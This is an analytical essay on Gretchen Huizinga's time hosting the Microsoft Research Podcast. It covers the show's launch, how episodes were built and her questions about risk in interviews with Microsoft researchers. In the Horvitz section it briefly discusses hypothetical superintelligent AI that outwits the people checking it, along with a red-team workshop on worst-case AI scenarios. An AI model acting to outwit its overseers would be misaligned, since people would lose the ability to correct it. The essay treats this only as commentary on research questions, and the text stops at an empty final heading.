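# Gretchen Huizinga as host of the Microsoft Research Podcast

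## What the podcast was for and how Huizinga came to host it

The Microsoft Research Podcast is an interview programme about computer science and related fields. Microsoft launched it in November 2017, and for the first two and a half years Gretchen Huizinga hosted it and held the title of executive producer. Her background was in education and media, not computing. She interviewed more than a hundred people, most of them from Microsoft Research, the company's research division, before the regular run of mostly weekly episodes stopped in July 2020. She returned in 2023 to host shorter series. The podcast is still running, and Microsoft Research released an episode on AI and medicine, hosted by other people, on 17 November 2026.

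### What Microsoft wanted from it

Huizinga (2017) introduced the podcast on Microsoft's website on 4 December 2017, a week after the first episode, in *New Microsoft Research Podcast invites you to log on, tune in*. She wrote that Microsoft Research had more than 1,200 researchers at seven labs in five countries, and sorted their work into intelligence, systems and theory. She did not name the labs, but in later episode descriptions Microsoft Research mentions Redmond, New York, Montreal, Beijing, India, Cambridge in England and Cambridge in Massachusetts, which would account for all seven.

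Within Microsoft, Microsoft Research is associated with the more academic kind of research. Jaime Teevan, the podcast's first guest, was both a Microsoft researcher and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. Many other employees also do research, including data scientists who study usage records and staff who interview customers, but their work is more directly tied to products.

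Huizinga called Microsoft Research "the most enigmatic division at Microsoft", and the podcast was meant to make it less enigmatic. Jones wrote in *A new weekly podcast offers an inside look at Microsoft Research*, a news item for the technology site Digital Trends, that the motive was the trouble a company that big has keeping the public informed about its research. Microsoft had already started several other podcasts that year, including one for people who try out early versions of Windows and one about coming technology, called .future.

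Huizinga described the podcast as a way for researchers to reach "a broad and curious audience". She wanted to balance the professional with the personal, and the technical with the human. The research came first, but listeners would also meet the researchers and learn what motivated and worried them.

The launch post reads like advertising. Huizinga listed ten fields, from data visualisation to quantum computing, and told readers that whatever was happening in them was happening at Microsoft Research. She reported that every researcher so far thought they had the best job in the world. The post is good evidence of what Microsoft intended, but it gives little indication of how well the interviews turned out. Over the following years, guests did discuss a wide range of work, including storing data in DNA, putting datacentres under the sea, cryptography that could withstand quantum computers,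 and software for people who use sign language.

### How Huizinga got the job

Tricia Mayer, then director of digital engagement for Microsoft Research, called Huizinga to ask whether she would like to host a new podcast about the division. Huizinga wrote that she was elated because the people there were the ones she had always wanted to talk to.

She had spent most of the previous decade studying the effects of digital media and technology on culture, and was finishing a doctorate on the subject. In the launch post she described herself as being as interested in computer science as "any person who can't do the math" could be. A later Seattle Pacific University biography describes her as an English major at heart and lists two master's degrees, one in mass communication and one in learning sciences and human development. According to *#WhoWeAre*, an AI and Faith interview with her, she had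 previously been a teacher, media producer, writer, adjunct professor, qualitative researcher, software product planner and director of a private family foundation.

One of those jobs had brought her fairly close to the podcast's subject. In *Righteous AI*, Huizinga (2022) recalled a year as a researcher at an educational software company that hoped to move into AI-driven personalised teaching. There she learned how software gets made, and how wide the gap can be between what customers expect and what a company can deliver on an unrealistic schedule. Her job ended when the company closed.

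There is no record of why Mayer picked her. The choice suited a show for a broad audience, because a host who cannot follow the mathematics has to ask for the explanations that lay listeners also need.

Huizinga's research training may also partly explain the format. She promised conversations that would be "purposeful, but not scripted". This resembles the semi-structured interview, a social science method in which the interviewer prepares topics and questions beforehand but departs from them when an answer suggests a better line of questioning. Huizinga later used the method for her dissertation. Her preparation shows in the first episode, Microsoft Research's *Snippets from the Revolution* (2017), where she brought up a paper of Teevan's that she had read, a slide deck from one of Teevan's presentations and a Stanford study of multitasking.

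Huizinga completed the doctorate at the University of Washington in 2022, with a dissertation on what Christian thought might add to the ethics of AI. She had been involved since 2019 with AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious traditions into debates about AI, so during the last part of the podcast's regular run she was interviewing AI researchers while also working on the ethics of AI.

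### Executive producer, host and publisher

Huizinga signed the launch post as both host and executive producer. An executive producer usually has overall responsibility for a programme, so she interviewed the researchers and, at least on paper, was also in charge of how their answers were used. The titles do not show who chose the guests or approved the final edit, and either decision could have mattered more than her questions.

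The publisher was the guests' employer. A Microsoft manager whose job was digital engagement recruited the host, Microsoft staff answered the questions, and Microsoft put the audio and the transcripts on its own website. An outside journalist who interviews a corporate researcher can publish something the company would rather not see. Huizinga was making the company's own programme, and a passage that Microsoft disliked need never have gone out. (There is no sign in the launch post that this happened. The arrangement simply made it possible.)

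Microsoft's podcast sometimes featured interviews with the company's own top executives. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, appeared in August 2018, and Brad Smith, the president, on 1 April 2020.

Some of Huizinga's questions plainly invited promotion. Towards the end of the first episode, she asked Teevan what she would like people to know about her research and about Microsoft Research in general. The question was friendly and natural for a programme meant to introduce the division, and an outside reporter would be less likely to ask it.

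Although Microsoft owned the show, it did cover awkward subjects. Its guests included Microsoft researchers who studied the harm that technology can do, such as Fernando Diaz, who talked about the social impacts of AI in June 2018. Huizinga credits the job with introducing her to AI ethics, through researchers who were starting to call out the technology's "mistakes, misrepresentations, and dangers". She gave this account later, while arguing for her own qualifications, but it does suggest that criticism of AI had a place on the programme, provided it came from Microsoft's own researchers. Judging how hard she pressed her guests would require reading the transcripts.

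### The regular run, 2017 to 2020

Microsoft gives two dates for the podcast's start. Microsoft Research's *Notes from the Productivity Revolution with Dr. Jaime Teevan* (2017) is numbered 001 in the podcast's feed and dated 27 November 2017. On the division's website, the same interview has a different title and is dated 28 November. Episode 2, an interview with the AI researcher Eric Horvitz, followed on 4 December, the day of the launch post. Huizinga had probably recorded a fair number of interviews by then, since she was already writing about a theme that had come up in every one.

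Jones told readers to expect a new episode every Monday, but by the spring of 2018 the usual day was Wednesday. Microsoft Research released a numbered episode every week from 4 April to 22 August that year, 21 in all.

Reruns helped keep that up. Five of the 21 were earlier interviews published again. One was Microsoft Research's *AI and Our Future With Machines with Dr. Eric Horvitz* (2018), which first appeared as number 2 and was rerun seven months later, in July, as number 033. Four more reruns covered the week of Thanksgiving and the weeks around Christmas. At this stage a rerun took the next free number, like a new episode. Microsoft later made the numbering clearer by keeping a rerun's old number and adding an "r", so the Kevin Scott interview was rerun in May 2020 as 036r.

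The regular run ended at episode 119, but at least nine of those numbers belong to reruns, which leaves at most 110 new episodes. That fits Huizinga's statement that she interviewed more than a hundred researchers. The two figures may differ because an episode could have several guests, such as the one from September 2018 that featured three interns.

The podcast departed from its regular schedule in the spring of 2020. After episode 114 on 8 April, Microsoft Research published four reruns in a row. A new interview followed on 13 May, then another rerun, then new episodes on 27 May, 3 June and 17 June. Episode 119, in which Stefan Saroiu explained an attack on computer memory called Rowhammer, came out on 8 July. Of the 14 Wednesdays from 8 April through 8 July, six had a new interview, five had a rerun and three had no episode.

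The pandemic is the most obvious explanation. Microsoft had sent its Redmond staff home that spring, and Huizinga had taken the job expecting to interview researchers in person. But this explanation is inferred only from the dates, and it fits the slowdown better than what came next, because people learned to record interviews from home fairly quickly. Huizinga herself later did so for her dissertation.

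### The gap and the hosts who followed

Episode 120 appeared on 5 May 2021, 43 weeks after episode 119. Huizinga was no longer the regular host when the podcast resumed.

Huizinga almost certainly hosted the podcast until the end of its regular run, although Microsoft's feed descriptions of episodes 116 to 119 do not name the host. She says she was executive producer and host for three years, and only two years and seven months separate the first episode from the 119th. The extra months could easily have been preparation before the launch. By the time of her dissertation interviews, more than a year into the pandemic, she was describing herself as "an unemployed doctoral student".

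When the podcast came back, researchers talked with one another. Episode 120 was about Excel as a programming language, and its description names only Andy Gordon and Simon Peyton Jones, both of Microsoft Research. Peyton Jones had been one of Huizinga's guests in January 2018. The economist Hunt Allcott, from the New England lab, then interviewed colleagues for a short series on economics. Jaime Teevan, who had been Huizinga's first guest, was the host in June 2021 for Microsoft Research's *New Future of Work* (2021).

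The podcast's artist credit also changed, from "Gretchen Huizinga, host" in a 2018 copy of Microsoft Research's feed to "Researchers across the Microsoft research community" in the 2026 feed.

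## How an episode was built and how technical work was explained

Seven transcripts from the regular run, dated between January 2018 and March 2020, follow much the same plan, although the guests had little in common beyond their employer. These are only seven of roughly 110 interviews, and Huizinga may have handled others differently.

The earliest of the seven episodes, *Functional Programming Languages and the Pursuit of Laziness* (Microsoft Research, 2018), is an interview with Simon Peyton Jones, who helped create the programming language Haskell. *Life at the Intersection of AI and Society with Dr. Ece Kamar* (Microsoft Research, 2018) followed two weeks later. An interview with Brian LaMacchia, the head of Microsoft Research's cryptography group, came out that August (Microsoft Research, 2018). Bill Buxton, the guest on *Designing the future with the help of the past with Bill Buxton*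 (Microsoft Research, 2018), worked on design, as did Haiyan Zhang, whose interview came out in February 2019 (Microsoft Research, 2019). *Optics for the cloud* (Microsoft Research, 2019) has two guests, Ant Rowstron and Mark Russinovich, who were trying to store data in glass. The last episode, *Engineering research to life with Gavin Jancke* (Microsoft Research, 2020), features Jancke, who manages a team that turns researchers' ideas into working hardware and software.

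The range of guests was wider still across the whole run. Microsoft Research lists an episode with Amos Miller, a blind product strategist who worked on technology for people with disabilities. Phil Spencer, the head of Microsoft's gaming business, appeared with the director of the Cambridge lab in June 2019, according to a later Microsoft Research list.

### The parts of an episode

An episode usually opens with a teaser, a clip of the guest from later in the conversation. LaMacchia's and Buxton's clips are almost word for word what they said in the interview, but the producers trimmed some of the others. Kamar's leaves out a passage in which she named things that machines could not do, such as reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances, and said the field was "not even close". Jancke's leaves out his remark that researchers are often naive about the last steps of getting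 an idea to work. Both cuts save time and make the guest sound a little more upbeat. The storage episode has no teaser and begins with a welcome from Huizinga.

Huizinga then says a line that is the same in all seven transcripts, giving her name and presenting the show as a way to get closer to new technology research and the people who do it.

After that she reads a scripted introduction that identifies the guest, often with a joke or an everyday image, and lists what the guest will do in the episode. LaMacchia "gives us an inside look" at cryptography, "explains what happens when good algorithms go bad" and "tells us why" work on new ones cannot wait. The last item before the closing "that and much more" is often a personal story or a small puzzle. One guest from 2019 explains how growing up on a dairy farm prepared him for AI research, and another reveals what a machine learning problem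 has to do with Harrison Ford's face. The introductions are also promotional. Huizinga says that Kamar "argues convincingly" for the value of humans before listeners have heard her arguments, and *Explore every episode of the podcast Microsoft Research Podcast*, an aggregator's copy of the feed, shows that Microsoft used the same text to advertise the episodes.

The interview starts with what the guest does. Short bursts of music divide it into parts, usually where the topic changes, though the Peyton Jones transcript marks none. Most of the personal questions come near the end. The table covers the six transcripts that each have only one guest.

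| Guest and date | "Gets you up in the morning" | "Keeps you up at night" | Asked for a career story | Asked for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Jones, January 2018 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kamar, January 2018 | No | No | Yes | No |
| LaMacchia, August 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buxton, October 2018 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang, February 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jancke, March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

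Huizinga had already used both quoted phrases in the launch post, but she didn't ask the two January guests either question, so she seems to have settled into the routine later in 2018. In 2020 she told Jancke that she asked for words of wisdom "at the end of every podcast", though she never asked Kamar.

The advice could be practical. LaMacchia told listeners interested in breaking codes that a US government competition had about sixty new algorithms for them to attack. Peyton Jones recalled sitting with a sharp pencil and a blank sheet of paper, waiting for great ideas, until a colleague told him to start on anything. Buxton recommended always being bad at something you love.

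To sign off, Huizinga thanks the guest and sends listeners to Microsoft's research website. The Zhang transcript stops at the thanks.

### The Ece Kamar interview

Kamar was a senior researcher in a group that studied how people and AI systems work together. When Huizinga asked what she did there, Kamar mostly described the group, and Huizinga asked again, "So, what do you do particularly?" Kamar said she worked on how AI could help people with daily tasks and how people could make up for AI's weaknesses. She quoted her doctoral adviser, Barbara Grosz, who liked to point out that we already know how to replicate human intelligence, because we have babies.

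Huizinga then suggested that one of the biggest misconceptions about AI was that it was more advanced than it was. Kamar agreed and said the field's founders had made the same mistake at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, when they thought a summer of hard work would bring AI quickly. People see a machine do one impressive thing and assume that harder things will soon follow. In Kamar's experience, however, each task needed its own careful engineering, and progress in recognising images did not make other kinds of thinking easier to automate. She concluded that general AI, which can handle many different kinds of task, was very far off.

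That view dates from January 2018. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours.

The next topic was blind spots. An AI model learns from examples that people choose, and it cannot learn what those examples leave out. Kamar said that collecting data was "not a real science" and that developers relied on their own assumptions about what to include. She cited a face recognition system that fails on people with dark skin because its developers had too few pictures of them.

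Huizinga restated this with an example about animals. A machine trained only on white cats and black dogs is shown a black cat and "thinks it's a dog because that's all it's been fed and told". She credited the example to Kamar, so her contribution was raising it at the right moment.

It is a good illustration. Colour alone separates cats from dogs in those pictures, so a model can classify them all correctly without learning anything about ears or snouts. Its developers could test it on more pictures of the same sort and notice nothing wrong. But the example differs slightly from the problem Kamar had just described. The face recognition system has too few examples of some people, while the animal classifier may have plenty of cats and dogs but has learned the wrong clue. The example also leaves out why blind spots matter: they can make a system work worse for one group of people than for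 another.

Huizinga asked how to fix flawed data. Kamar compared AI with ordinary software, where engineers had spent decades learning to find and repair faults, and said AI developers now needed similar tools. In her research, Kamar used human judgement to work out where a system was failing. Locating the failure is harder when several AI components feed into one another, because a mistake in one can show up as a fault elsewhere.

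Huizinga brought up a second misconception, that machines do not make mistakes, and used it to introduce the phrase "humans-in-the-loop". Kamar first explained the phrase in abstract terms, saying that people act as teachers while a system is being trained, used and repaired. When Huizinga asked, "What does that look like?", Kamar gave a much clearer answer, describing online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, where developers pay many people to do very small tasks, like labelling data or checking a system's answers.

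After a musical break, Huizinga turned to *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report Kamar had helped write for AI100, a Stanford project that plans to study AI's effects on society every five years for a century. Huizinga asked for the main points on behalf of people who might not read "that dense report". Kamar objected mildly that it had a nice summary at the beginning, and later said the whole report was written so that anyone could understand it. She said its eighteen authors had seen little evidence of general intelligence or machine consciousness that should worry anyone at the time. They were worried about bias, fairness, reliability and whether people could get an explanation for a system's decisions. They also thought researchers were paying too little attention to building AI that could work as a member of a team.

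Kamar said this work needed lawyers, doctors and teachers as well as computer scientists, and mentioned the Partnership on AI, through which large companies including Microsoft were developing good practices. Huizinga replied that one would hope people were aware "there's always unintended consequences of any particular technology, so…" but did not finish the sentence or turn it into a question. Kamar then changed the subject to public perception and the need for good experiences with AI instead of "a cloud of fear". Huizinga went along with this and asked how researchers could correct the picture of AI that people got from films and television.

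Kamar suggested letting users say when a system had failed them. Huizinga asked where that would go, and Kamar said it could be as simple as a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. She then criticised her own field for working hard to get from 98% to 98.5% accuracy on existing data while spending very little time watching what its systems did in the real world.

Kamar wanted the industry to get things right before regulators forced it to. She also warned that rules written without technical advice could backfire. A company that collects no information about its users' race or sex, for instance, cannot check whether its product works worse for some groups.

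Huizinga next asked about the "3 Ds", her own slogan for disruption, displacement and distribution, which were too many large subjects for one question. Kamar talked about jobs, which she expected to change more than vanish, and neither of them explained what distribution meant. Kamar was more specific about people and machines working together. She said that in a study of breast cancer images, a machine did nearly as well as radiologists, but pairing the two cut the human mistakes by 85%. This can happen because the machine and the doctor tend to get different images wrong, so each can catch some of the other's errors.

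Near the end, Huizinga asked what should concern or interest us about people forming emotional connections with machines. Kamar described an experiment from her student days in which people treated the same algorithm differently depending on whether she told them it was a person. She thought an attachment might sometimes help, for example with lonely users of XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China. Huizinga then asked how Kamar had come to Microsoft Research, heard about two internships in 2007 and 2008, and closed the episode without returning to the concerns.

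### Jokes, comparisons and quotations

Huizinga restated fairly little of what Kamar told her. She took a larger part in the explaining in other interviews, sometimes by joking. When Peyton Jones said his favourite programming languages are "lazy", she told him that laziness "wasn't a virtuous quality in our household". He explained that most languages work out all the inputs to a function before running it, whereas a lazy language passes the function instructions for working them out and follows those instructions only if the result is needed. One part of a chess program can then describe every possible sequence of moves while another decides which are worth exploring, without the program building the whole impossibly large set.

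Laziness made it difficult to predict when a program would do something like print a line of text, and Peyton Jones said this had forced him and his colleagues to invent a technique based on "monads". He never said what a monad was, and Huizinga did not ask. But when Rowstron used the word "voxel" while describing how a laser writes data into glass, she told him to explain it "because not everyone will know". He described a microscopic structure, a bit like an upside-down iceberg, whose depth and angle store the data. When he checked that this made sense, she answered, "Well, to someone it does…"

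With LaMacchia, Huizinga used a supermarket comparison, asking whether mathematics could have a "sell by date". He said partly yes, because codes get weaker as attackers gain computing power and mathematicians find new methods. But a code can also fail overnight, whereas food spoils more or less on schedule. Correcting the comparison led him to the most interesting part of his answer, the story of MD5, a function that turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody should be able to find two messages with the same fingerprint, but in 2004 the mathematician Xiaoyun Wang stood up at a conference and showed the audience a pair.

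Huizinga relied on quotations in the Buxton episode. She opened with Confucius, who told his pupils to study the past if they wanted to foresee the future. The quotation suited Buxton, a designer who had collected more than a thousand old mice, joysticks, smart watches and other devices, and who argued that a new technology takes at least twenty years to get from a clear idea to a billion-dollar industry. He said the mouse impressed everyone who saw it in 1968 but did not reach every desk until Windows 95. Huizinga then quoted Proust, who described discovery as "having new eyes", and asked what that meant for innovation. Buxton replied that the next big thing would be a better relationship between the devices people already had, rather than a thing, because many simple gadgets can together become too complex for anyone to manage.

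Huizinga had less success with a quotation from T.S. Eliot. She quoted his lines about wisdom lost in knowledge and knowledge lost in information, and asked Buxton about the idea that enough data and computing power would eventually produce wisdom. Buxton joked that Eliot had left out two levels, data and noise. He then spoke at some length about keeping expectations realistic, but didn't quite say whether he believed the idea.

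Buxton also corrected one of her summaries. He had been arguing that designers should spend longer working out which problem to solve, and she took this to mean that companies would have to rethink "what we make time for". He replied that companies regularly find three extra months at the end of a project, when it costs the most to run, while an extra month at the start is cheap because the team is still small.

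In the Zhang interview, one of Huizinga's summaries lost something, and nobody corrected her. Zhang's projects included a play mat that tracks toys and hand gestures, and a sensor that lets children with cystic fibrosis control a video game with their breathing exercises. The third was Project Emma, named after Emma Lawton, a graphic designer with Parkinson's disease whose hand shook more when she tried to draw. Zhang's team knew that the ticking of a metronome can help some patients who freeze while walking, and that other researchers had tried vibration on different kinds of tremor. They built a wristband with small vibrating motors, hoping that a rhythm would "somehow circumvent" whatever was causing the shaking. They also built devices that held the hand steady mechanically. The wristband worked very well for Lawton, which surprised the team.

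Huizinga called it "a vibration tool that can keep you from shaking". The phrase is vivid and easier to remember than Zhang's account, but it leaves out the hypothesis and the surprise. A listener could also think that the band physically steadies the hand, as the rival devices were meant to do. And "you" implies that the band would work for anyone with a tremor, when the result was for one woman. Whether it would help others was still an open question a year later, when Jancke told Huizinga that he had written software to help clinicians measure how patients' tremors responded to different vibrations.

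## Her questions about risk and social effects

In the launch post, Huizinga promised that listeners would find out what keeps researchers up at night. In seven more interviews from the regular run, she asked what could go wrong with the guest's research or what worried the guest about it. The guests were Eric Horvitz, Saleema Amershi and Siddhartha Sen (AI), Mary Czerwinski (software that responds to people's emotions), Krysta Svore (quantum computing), Kristin Lauter (cryptography) and Nancy Baym (social media).

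| Guest and date | Huizinga's words | Place in the interview | What the guest talked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz, December 2017 | "what do you say to the modern day technology naysayers?" | Middle | A meeting about worst-case AI scenarios |
| Svore, January 2018 | "is there anything in what you've just said that keeps you up at night" | Last question | Wanting faster progress |
| Lauter, April 2018 | "Is there anything that keeps you up at night in your field?" | Last question | The low number of women in science |
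| Czerwinski, April 2018 | "Is there anything, particularly, that keeps you up at night, Mary?" | Near the end | Children who learn to talk like machines |
| Baym, September 2018 | "anything that should keep us up at night" | Near the end | Whether her subject still mattered enough |
| Amershi, February 2020 | "what keeps you up at night?" | Before the career story | The need for policies and more varied teams |
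| Sen, May 2020 | "gives you cause for concern or keeps you up at night" | Before the career story | AI that hurts someone despite a safeguard |

I found some of the seven interviews by searching for the question's wording, so they do not show how often she asked it. The solo interviews with Peyton Jones, Kamar, LaMacchia, Buxton, Zhang and Jancke bring the total to thirteen. She used the phrase "up at night" in nine of the thirteen, but not with Horvitz, Peyton Jones, Kamar or Buxton.

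On air she made the habit sound more regular than that. She told Baym that she asked every researcher "some version of the question", which could include many different questions, and told Amershi that she asked all her guests "the same thing".

Only Czerwinski and Sen named a specific way their own kind of technology could do harm. Horvitz and Amershi mostly described how to deal with harms, and the other three talked about something else.

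### The Eric Horvitz interview

In her second episode, Huizinga interviewed Horvitz, whom she introduced as the managing director of Microsoft Research. She began with what she called a huge question, the goal of AI. According to the Microsoft Research transcript, Horvitz answered with his own goal, which was to understand how tangles of neurons produce a mind. He had started in biophysics and moved to computer science because he thought computation was the most promising way to study intelligence.

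Horvitz's doctoral work was about making decisions when time is short. He imagined a patient gasping for breath who has one of two problems that need different treatments. A computer that reasons for longer will give a better answer, but the patient gets worse in the meantime, so the computer also has to estimate the value of thinking longer. When Huizinga remarked that waiting can do harm but acting too soon can do far more, Horvitz told her she had just written the abstract of his dissertation.

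She then asked about his hopes for collaboration between people and machines. He wanted systems that could identify what a person was likely to forget and when to step in. As an example, he described work at Johns Hopkins in which a surgeon and a robot take turns on the same stitch.

Huizinga then brought up one of Horvitz's favourite books, David McCullough's biography of the Wright brothers. Horvitz had once commented that aviation went from canvas flapping on a beach to the Boeing 707 in fifty summers. He had bought copies of the book for his team, partly because heavier-than-air flight had also looked hopeless. He said that AI in 2017 had less common sense than a toddler, but he wondered whether another fifty summers might bring "a whole new world".

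She used the same book to introduce the opposite view. An observer of the brothers' early efforts had said that people there believed in "a good God, a bad devil and a hot hell", and believed even more firmly that God did not intend man to fly. She asked what Horvitz would say to modern naysayers, particularly the brilliant and successful technologists who warn that "We're summoning the demon". She named nobody, but the phrase comes from a talk Elon Musk gave at MIT in 2014.

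It was a bold question for a company podcast, and nothing Horvitz had said required it. But comparing Musk to the observer made it easier to answer. Everyone knows the observer was wrong about flight, so the comparison suggests that Musk is wrong in the same way. Their warnings are quite different, though, because the observer thought people were not supposed to fly, whereas Musk fears what happens if AI works.

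Horvitz said that such comments resonated with him, because anyone who expects to build systems with human abilities can also imagine more powerful versions that outwit people. He thought much of the work needed to make present systems safe in high-stakes uses would also help with superintelligent ones, and concluded that "we're on the right track I think". This deserved a follow-up, because a method that makes a medical system reliable may fail on a system that can outwit the people checking it, the case he had just raised.

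He then described a meeting that he and some colleagues had organised that February. It was called "Envisioning and Disrupting Adverse AI Outcomes", though they had first planned to call it "Envisioning and Disrupting our Worst-Case AI Nightmares". They asked about 50 computer scientists and people in related fields to write down what they feared. On a form, the participants had to say whether the disaster would be permanent or temporary, and whether it involved lives or politics. They also had to set out every step leading to it and make the account "bulletproof", because a red team would defend it while a blue team tried to tear it apart in front of everyone. The meeting had six scenarios.

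"What could possibly go wrong?" said Huizinga. Horvitz replied that this was what the meeting was all about.

The joke was well timed, but it took the place of an obvious question about what the six scenarios were and whether the blue team managed to break any of them. Huizinga did not ask and Horvitz never said, so listeners learned a good deal about how the experts had argued but nothing about what they feared.

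Horvitz said it feels better to get active than to worry, and that researchers should look for failures early and try to solve them. "Now if we can't," he added, "let's have a good time now and enjoy it while we can." He was probably half joking, and he immediately said he was optimistic. An outside interviewer would probably still have questioned the remark. Huizinga instead summed up his philosophy as approaching AI "with a positive outlook", unlike the Luddites, who put wrenches in the machines, or the Amish, who accept buttons but not zippers.

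Her summary left out the meeting, the form and the two teams, and it grouped people who worry about AI with people who reject technology. Horvitz had just spent several minutes describing his own worries. He agreed that nobody would stop the science but returned to the risks, saying the question was whether researchers could invest enough in being careful and think broadly about "what could go wrong along the way".

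The conversation moved on to how technology could make life more meaningful. Horvitz had been listening to a song composed by the chatbot XiaoIce, and found it beautiful. But a country song had recently brought a tear to his eye, and he doubted that a machine's song ever would. He wanted the singer to have lived through what the song was about, and he expected people to value human teachers, doctors and artists more as automation spread. Huizinga said this made her "so happy that you are actually running this joint".

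She made the remark several minutes after the exchange about danger, in response to what he had said about human songwriters. It is therefore poor evidence that she had become less concerned about the risks, though it sounds damning out of context. It shows how warm the interview was, and that she felt free to tell a senior guest she was glad he was in charge. The rest of the interview was about his career and his advice for students.

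### Mary Czerwinski and software that reads emotions

Huizinga was more persistent four months later, in Microsoft Research's *Getting good VIBEs from your computer with Dr. Mary Czerwinski* (2018). Czerwinski, a cognitive psychologist, led a group developing software that used a camera and microphone to infer how its user felt. It might hold back notifications while someone was concentrating, or suggest a walk when stress built up. The researchers were already trying it on themselves, and many people in Czerwinski's building were letting software classify their emotions as they worked. The group had thousands of hours of results.

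Huizinga had watched a talk in which Czerwinski's video kept failing to play. About the third time, Czerwinski smiled broadly and said, "That's just great!" Huizinga asked how a machine would know that Czerwinski wasn't delighted. Czerwinski said it would need to watch a person for a long time and know what else was happening, such as the video failing. Watching people for that long would make the privacy problem worse.

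Huizinga asked what had happened to "good old-fashioned self-discipline", and Czerwinski admitted that people had trained themselves to switch tasks constantly. In one of Czerwinski's studies, participants went without social media, notifications and phones for eight hours a day, and a couple of them were shocked by how much time they got back. Huizinga asked whether people now needed technology to save them from technology. Czerwinski said she had told a journalist exactly that the day before, and she stood by it.

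Huizinga then asked whether people risked "outsourcing" skills they need for emotional growth. Czerwinski did not think her own software went that far. But she said robots that look after children and elderly people would be a kind of outsourcing, "possibly a necessary one", and that researchers had to study the effects.

Huizinga raised privacy concerns, asking what would be watching her and how people could reconcile wanting to know themselves better with their "fear of big brother". Czerwinski said the system sent no identifying information to the cloud and that researchers could not look at a user's data. Huizinga then asked, "And so, is it encrypted? I mean, how would I be confident?"

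Czerwinski repeated that nobody could identify users unless they supplied a code, but did not say whether the data was encrypted. Huizinga mentioned that she had just interviewed Lauter, the cryptographer. Czerwinski said her group would surely use Lauter's work and that it would be "a good thing to have", to which Huizinga replied, "Oh, good." Czerwinski's answer suggests that her group was not using the work yet.

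Huizinga asked the right question twice, then accepted a plan as an answer. She also did not ask what an employer might do with a record of its staff's moods, even though the software was being used on employees in a large company's office.

Huizinga and Czerwinski had discussed risks for much of the interview before Huizinga asked her stock question. Czerwinski worried that people, especially the young, would copy the way machines talk, and that machines did not yet adjust what they said to a listener's age. She said a child might one day spend more time with a robot than with a teaching assistant. She also wondered how to make a machine's conversation feel natural while leaving no doubt that it was a machine. Huizinga said she did not want to be "fooled by the Turing Test", in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. When Czerwinski said society needed a plan, Huizinga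 asked, "You doing that?", and Czerwinski said she was thinking hard about it.

### Nancy Baym and social media

Baym, a communication scholar in the New England lab, was the guest on Microsoft Research's *Playing to the crowd and other social media mandates* (2018). Her job was partly to spot social problems with technology, and she said her group could warn the people who build it about uses and consequences they had not thought of. For example, most communication tools push people towards sharing, although people also need privacy and distance. She wanted designers to make it easier to adjust the balance between sharing and privacy.

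Baym was sceptical about many of the usual fears about new technology. When the telephone was new, she said, people worried that women would spend all their time talking on it and stop voting. Huizinga brought up Baym's phrase "moral panic", which refers to the conviction that a new technology will ruin the young.

Baym's new book was about musicians whose advisers told them to make money by connecting with fans online. Huizinga was sceptical and asked whether there was any evidence that this worked. Baym replied that it works for some people some of the time, but that nobody knew whether it works reliably for most. Huizinga added that keeping up a presence online is work. Baym said this was exactly the point of the book, and that the work never ends because a phone can turn even a quiet Sunday coffee into material for followers.

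When Huizinga complained about people who share too much, Baym disagreed. Baym said that reports on a child's mild fever bored her but the child's grandmother might want them, so whether information is "too much" depends on who receives it. Huizinga called this a reminder "to have grace".

Soon afterwards, Huizinga asked a longer version of her stock question, about what kept Baym up at night and what ought to keep everyone else up. Baym answered the first part, saying that at four in the morning she sometimes wondered whether it was still acceptable to study ordinary relationships in such frightening times, and whether she should switch to social movements. She reassured herself with the thought that much of the trouble came from people not showing one another grace, a word Huizinga had used a few minutes earlier.

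The answer was candid, and a reporter with a list of social media's harms might not have got it. But it was about the value of Baym's work and would not trouble a technology company. Huizinga came closer to doing that when she next asked why a company like Microsoft would pay people to study and publish such things: "What's in it for them?" Baym said her lab's director thought of researchers as a portfolio of investments, any of which might suddenly become valuable. She also said computing was now so social that a technology company needed people who understood social life. Her reasons were sensible, though she gave no example of a product that Microsoft had changed because of her research.

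### Her reason for asking

Huizinga explained the habit to her guest, Sen, in episode 116, which Microsoft Research (2020) published on 27 May 2020. She told him that she always asked "what could possibly go wrong" at about that point in an interview, the line she had used as a joke with Horvitz. She said she wanted to know that he had "an eye to the risks as well as the rewards" of research.

Huizinga's aim was modest. She was checking whether guests had thought about risk, and mentioning almost any worry was enough. This may explain why she so often moved on after one answer.

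Sen was developing safeguards, which are separate programs that watch an AI system's decisions and override any that would break a safety rule. A safeguard keeps a margin of safety that shrinks while the system is doing well and grows when conditions change. Sen compared this adjustment to a parent raising a child's training wheels. When Huizinga asked what worried him, he said that his methods took advantage of the fact that a small breach of the rule did no harm in many of the uses he had studied. He didn't know how a system could keep learning where even the slightest breach was unacceptable. He also wondered how people should respond when an AI system with a safeguard hurts someone anyway, and concluded that in some jobs "you just don't want to replace a human".

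The same question could also produce almost nothing about risk. In Microsoft Research's *The Future is Quantum with Dr. Krysta Svore* (2018), Svore first gave a useful answer about risk when Huizinga asked what quantum computers would mean for cryptography. A large enough machine could break RSA, a widely used encryption method, but Svore said that there were methods believed to resist such an attack and that replacing the old software might take a decade. Later Huizinga said they should also look at the "big potential for bad", but then asked how quickly a quantum computer could solve hard problems, and Svore talked about speed. When Huizinga asked what kept her up at night, Svore said she wanted to get there faster and that the work was so exciting "it's hard to want to go to sleep", and Huizinga replied "That's awesome" and ended the interview.

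In Microsoft Research's *Tales from the cryptography lab with Dr. Kristin Lauter* (2018), Lauter said, "Nothing really keeps me up at night," then named the low number of women in scientific careers as the problem she would like to solve. She had said earlier that women made up only 5 to 10 percent of the mathematics faculty at the top research universities. This is a real problem, but not a risk of cryptography. Huizinga called it a good problem to solve and thanked her.

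### Could she press Microsoft's own researchers?

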